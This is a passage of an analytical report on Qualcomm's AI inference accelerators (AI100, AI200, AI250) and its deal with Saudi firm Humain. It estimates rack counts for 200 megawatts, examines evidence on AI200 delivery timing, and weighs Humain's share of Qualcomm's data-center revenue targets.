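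Qualcomm gives the AI250 an "effective" bandwidth of 133 terabytes per second per card, 18 times the AI200's, but most of this data never reaches the main processor. The last row of the table shows the earlier single-user ceiling calculated for the 70-billion-parameter Llama with MXFP6 weights.

| | AI100 Ultra | AI200 | AI250 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Memory per card | 128 GB | 768 GB | 768 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per card | 0.55 TB/s | 7.4 TB/s | 133 TB/s (effective) |
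| Cards per rack | varies | 56 | 56 |
| Rated power per rack | varies | 140 kW | 140 kW |
| Ceiling for one user, tokens per second | 10 | 135 | 2,400 |

Other limits, such as communication between chips, would probably keep an AI250 well below 2,400 tokens per second. Its figures are also design values. On its July earnings call, Qualcomm (2026) said it had finished designing the first HBC chip, had sent it for manufacturing, and planned to demonstrate working silicon in the coming quarters. Cristiano Amon, the chief executive, said prospective customers wanted to see how the silicon performed before committing. Humain had included the AI250 in its plan nine months earlier, when there was no such chip to test.

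### How many racks make 200 megawatts

When Qualcomm announced the AI200 in October 2025, it rated the rack at 160 kilowatts. At that rating, 200 megawatts would run 1,250 racks (200,000 ÷ 160), or 70,000 cards. At the current rating of 140 kilowatts, the same power would run about 1,430 racks, or 80,000 cards.

Both results hold only if all the power goes to the racks. Qualcomm has not said whether the 200 megawatts include cooling and the building's other needs. If those took a fifth of the power, 160 megawatts would be left, enough for about 1,000 racks of 160 kilowatts each, or about 56,000 cards.

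With 1,250 AI200 racks, Humain would have about 920 times the memory bandwidth of the 1,024 Ultra cards and about five times that of the 13,000 AMD GPUs it planned to deploy during 2026. The AI100 delivery does not make Qualcomm one of Humain's main suppliers, but the full plan would.

The racks would need a lot of memory during a shortage. At 768 GB each, 70,000 cards hold 54 million gigabytes, as much as 4.5 million phones with 12 GB each. *Qualcomm FY2026 Revenue Falls 2% to $43.24 Billion* (Baburajan, 2026) cites a count of 255 million phones shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. Humain's share of the memory market would therefore be small, and the shortage is more likely to make the racks expensive than impossible to build.

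### The search for AI200 deliveries

Qualcomm's 2026 statements suggest a later start than the October plan did. In March Qualcomm wrote that AI200 racks "will begin deployment this year". In April Amon still described its high-performance inference accelerators as in development, according to LSEG's transcript. At the investor day in June, the finance chief, Akash Palkhiwala, did not expect accelerator revenue until the second half of fiscal 2027, which begins in late March 2027.

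The March and June statements can both be true. The first racks could be too few to matter financially, or Qualcomm might record the revenue only after Humain has tested and accepted the racks. The schedule could also have slipped. Tony Pialis, who runs the data-center business, went straight to the AI250 and AI300 when he presented the accelerators to investors in June. On the July call, neither Amon nor Palkhiwala mentioned Humain or the AI200.

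The November results clarified little. Baburajan lists Amazon, Meta, SpaceX and Google among the customers Qualcomm wants to do more business with, but not Humain. Baburajan also counts three customers for custom chips and AI accelerators but names only Amazon. Humain could be one of the other two, since in June Qualcomm had two large cloud companies buying custom chips and Humain buying accelerators.

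Interviews about Saudi Arabia are more enthusiastic but no more specific. In *Qualcomm views Saudi AI boom as opportunity for industrial tech*, Albasrawi (2026) reports that Qualcomm's executives saw the best prospects in industry and in "sovereign" data centers, which keep a country's data under its own control. Yaqoub told Al-Eqtisadiah that Qualcomm's AI engineering center at Humain is providing technical support, so the center has opened, though perhaps not in December 2025 as planned. The support could involve preparing for AI200 racks or maintaining the AI100s.

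The number of AI200 racks that Humain has ordered, received or switched on is not public. Qualcomm's results for the quarter that begins in late March 2027 may include the first financial sign of them. A photograph of AI200 racks in Riyadh, or a price list for renting them, could appear sooner.

### Humain's share of Qualcomm's data-center business

In November 2025 Qualcomm forecast that its data-center sales would start to grow in fiscal 2028, and Amon said the Humain deal would probably bring some of them forward to fiscal 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Qualcomm CEO Amon*. By June 2026 Qualcomm was aiming for $5 billion in data-center revenue in fiscal 2027, but it expected most of that to come from customers other than Humain.

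Palkhiwala told investors that two hyperscalers, companies that operate the world's largest data centers, would each bring in more than $1 billion that year. They are buying custom silicon, chips that Qualcomm helps design and manufacture to a single customer's specifications. Palkhiwala called this "by far" the largest part of the revenue and added that Humain would be "a significant portion of it as well", without giving a number. The hyperscalers' purchases leave less than $3 billion of the revenue for everything else, including Qualcomm's networking chips.

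Pialis said at Qualcomm's investor day that "a few gigawatts" of complete infrastructure could be enough to reach the company's fiscal 2029 target of $15 billion. If "a few" means three, 200 megawatts would bring in very roughly $1 billion, or a fifth of the fiscal 2027 target. The real price could easily be half or twice that. Accelerator revenue will arrive only late in fiscal 2027, so much of the revenue from an order this size would probably come in later years.

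The AI100 is almost absent from these forecasts. Amon told the same investors that the chip's purpose was "to start understanding how we need to mature our software stack", and that new models could now run on Qualcomm's accelerator within 24 hours. That fits the view that Humain's AI100 racks are practice for the AI200.

Amazon has since become the more important customer. On 8 September 2026 Qualcomm announced an agreement with Amazon covering several generations of products. It includes custom chips for AI inference and optical connections for Amazon's cloud business, according to Baburajan. Amazon had rented out servers with AI100 cards since 2023, but the new agreement is for chips made to Amazon's requirements. It therefore adds little evidence that large buyers want the AI200, though it makes Qualcomm's data-center business less dependent on Humain.

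It might also leave Humain competing for production capacity. *The chips are down* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Amon telling analysts in November, "We don't have a demand issue; it's a supply issue". In June, however, he had said that Qualcomm had secured enough manufacturing capacity and memory for the $5 billion target. There is no evidence that Qualcomm has put Amazon's orders ahead of Humain's.

Accounts of Qualcomm's November results disagree about its data-center revenue. Wheatley reports $650 million for the quarter that ended in September, while Baburajan gives that amount as a minimum forecast for the following quarter. The September quarter's figures support Baburajan's version. Phones brought in $5.14 billion, cars $1.99 billion and connected devices $1.89 billion. These add up to $9.02 billion, which is all of Qualcomm's chip revenue, so there was no separate $650 million from data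 centers. If the amount were included in connected devices, the rest of that business would have shrunk by almost a third in a year.

With $650 million in the first quarter, Qualcomm would need to average $1.45 billion in each of the other three to reach $5 billion. It expects to end the year at an annual rate of $7 billion, or $1.75 billion a quarter, so the target is at least consistent with its own forecast. The early revenue should come from custom chips and networking, so it would not be a measure of progress at Humain.
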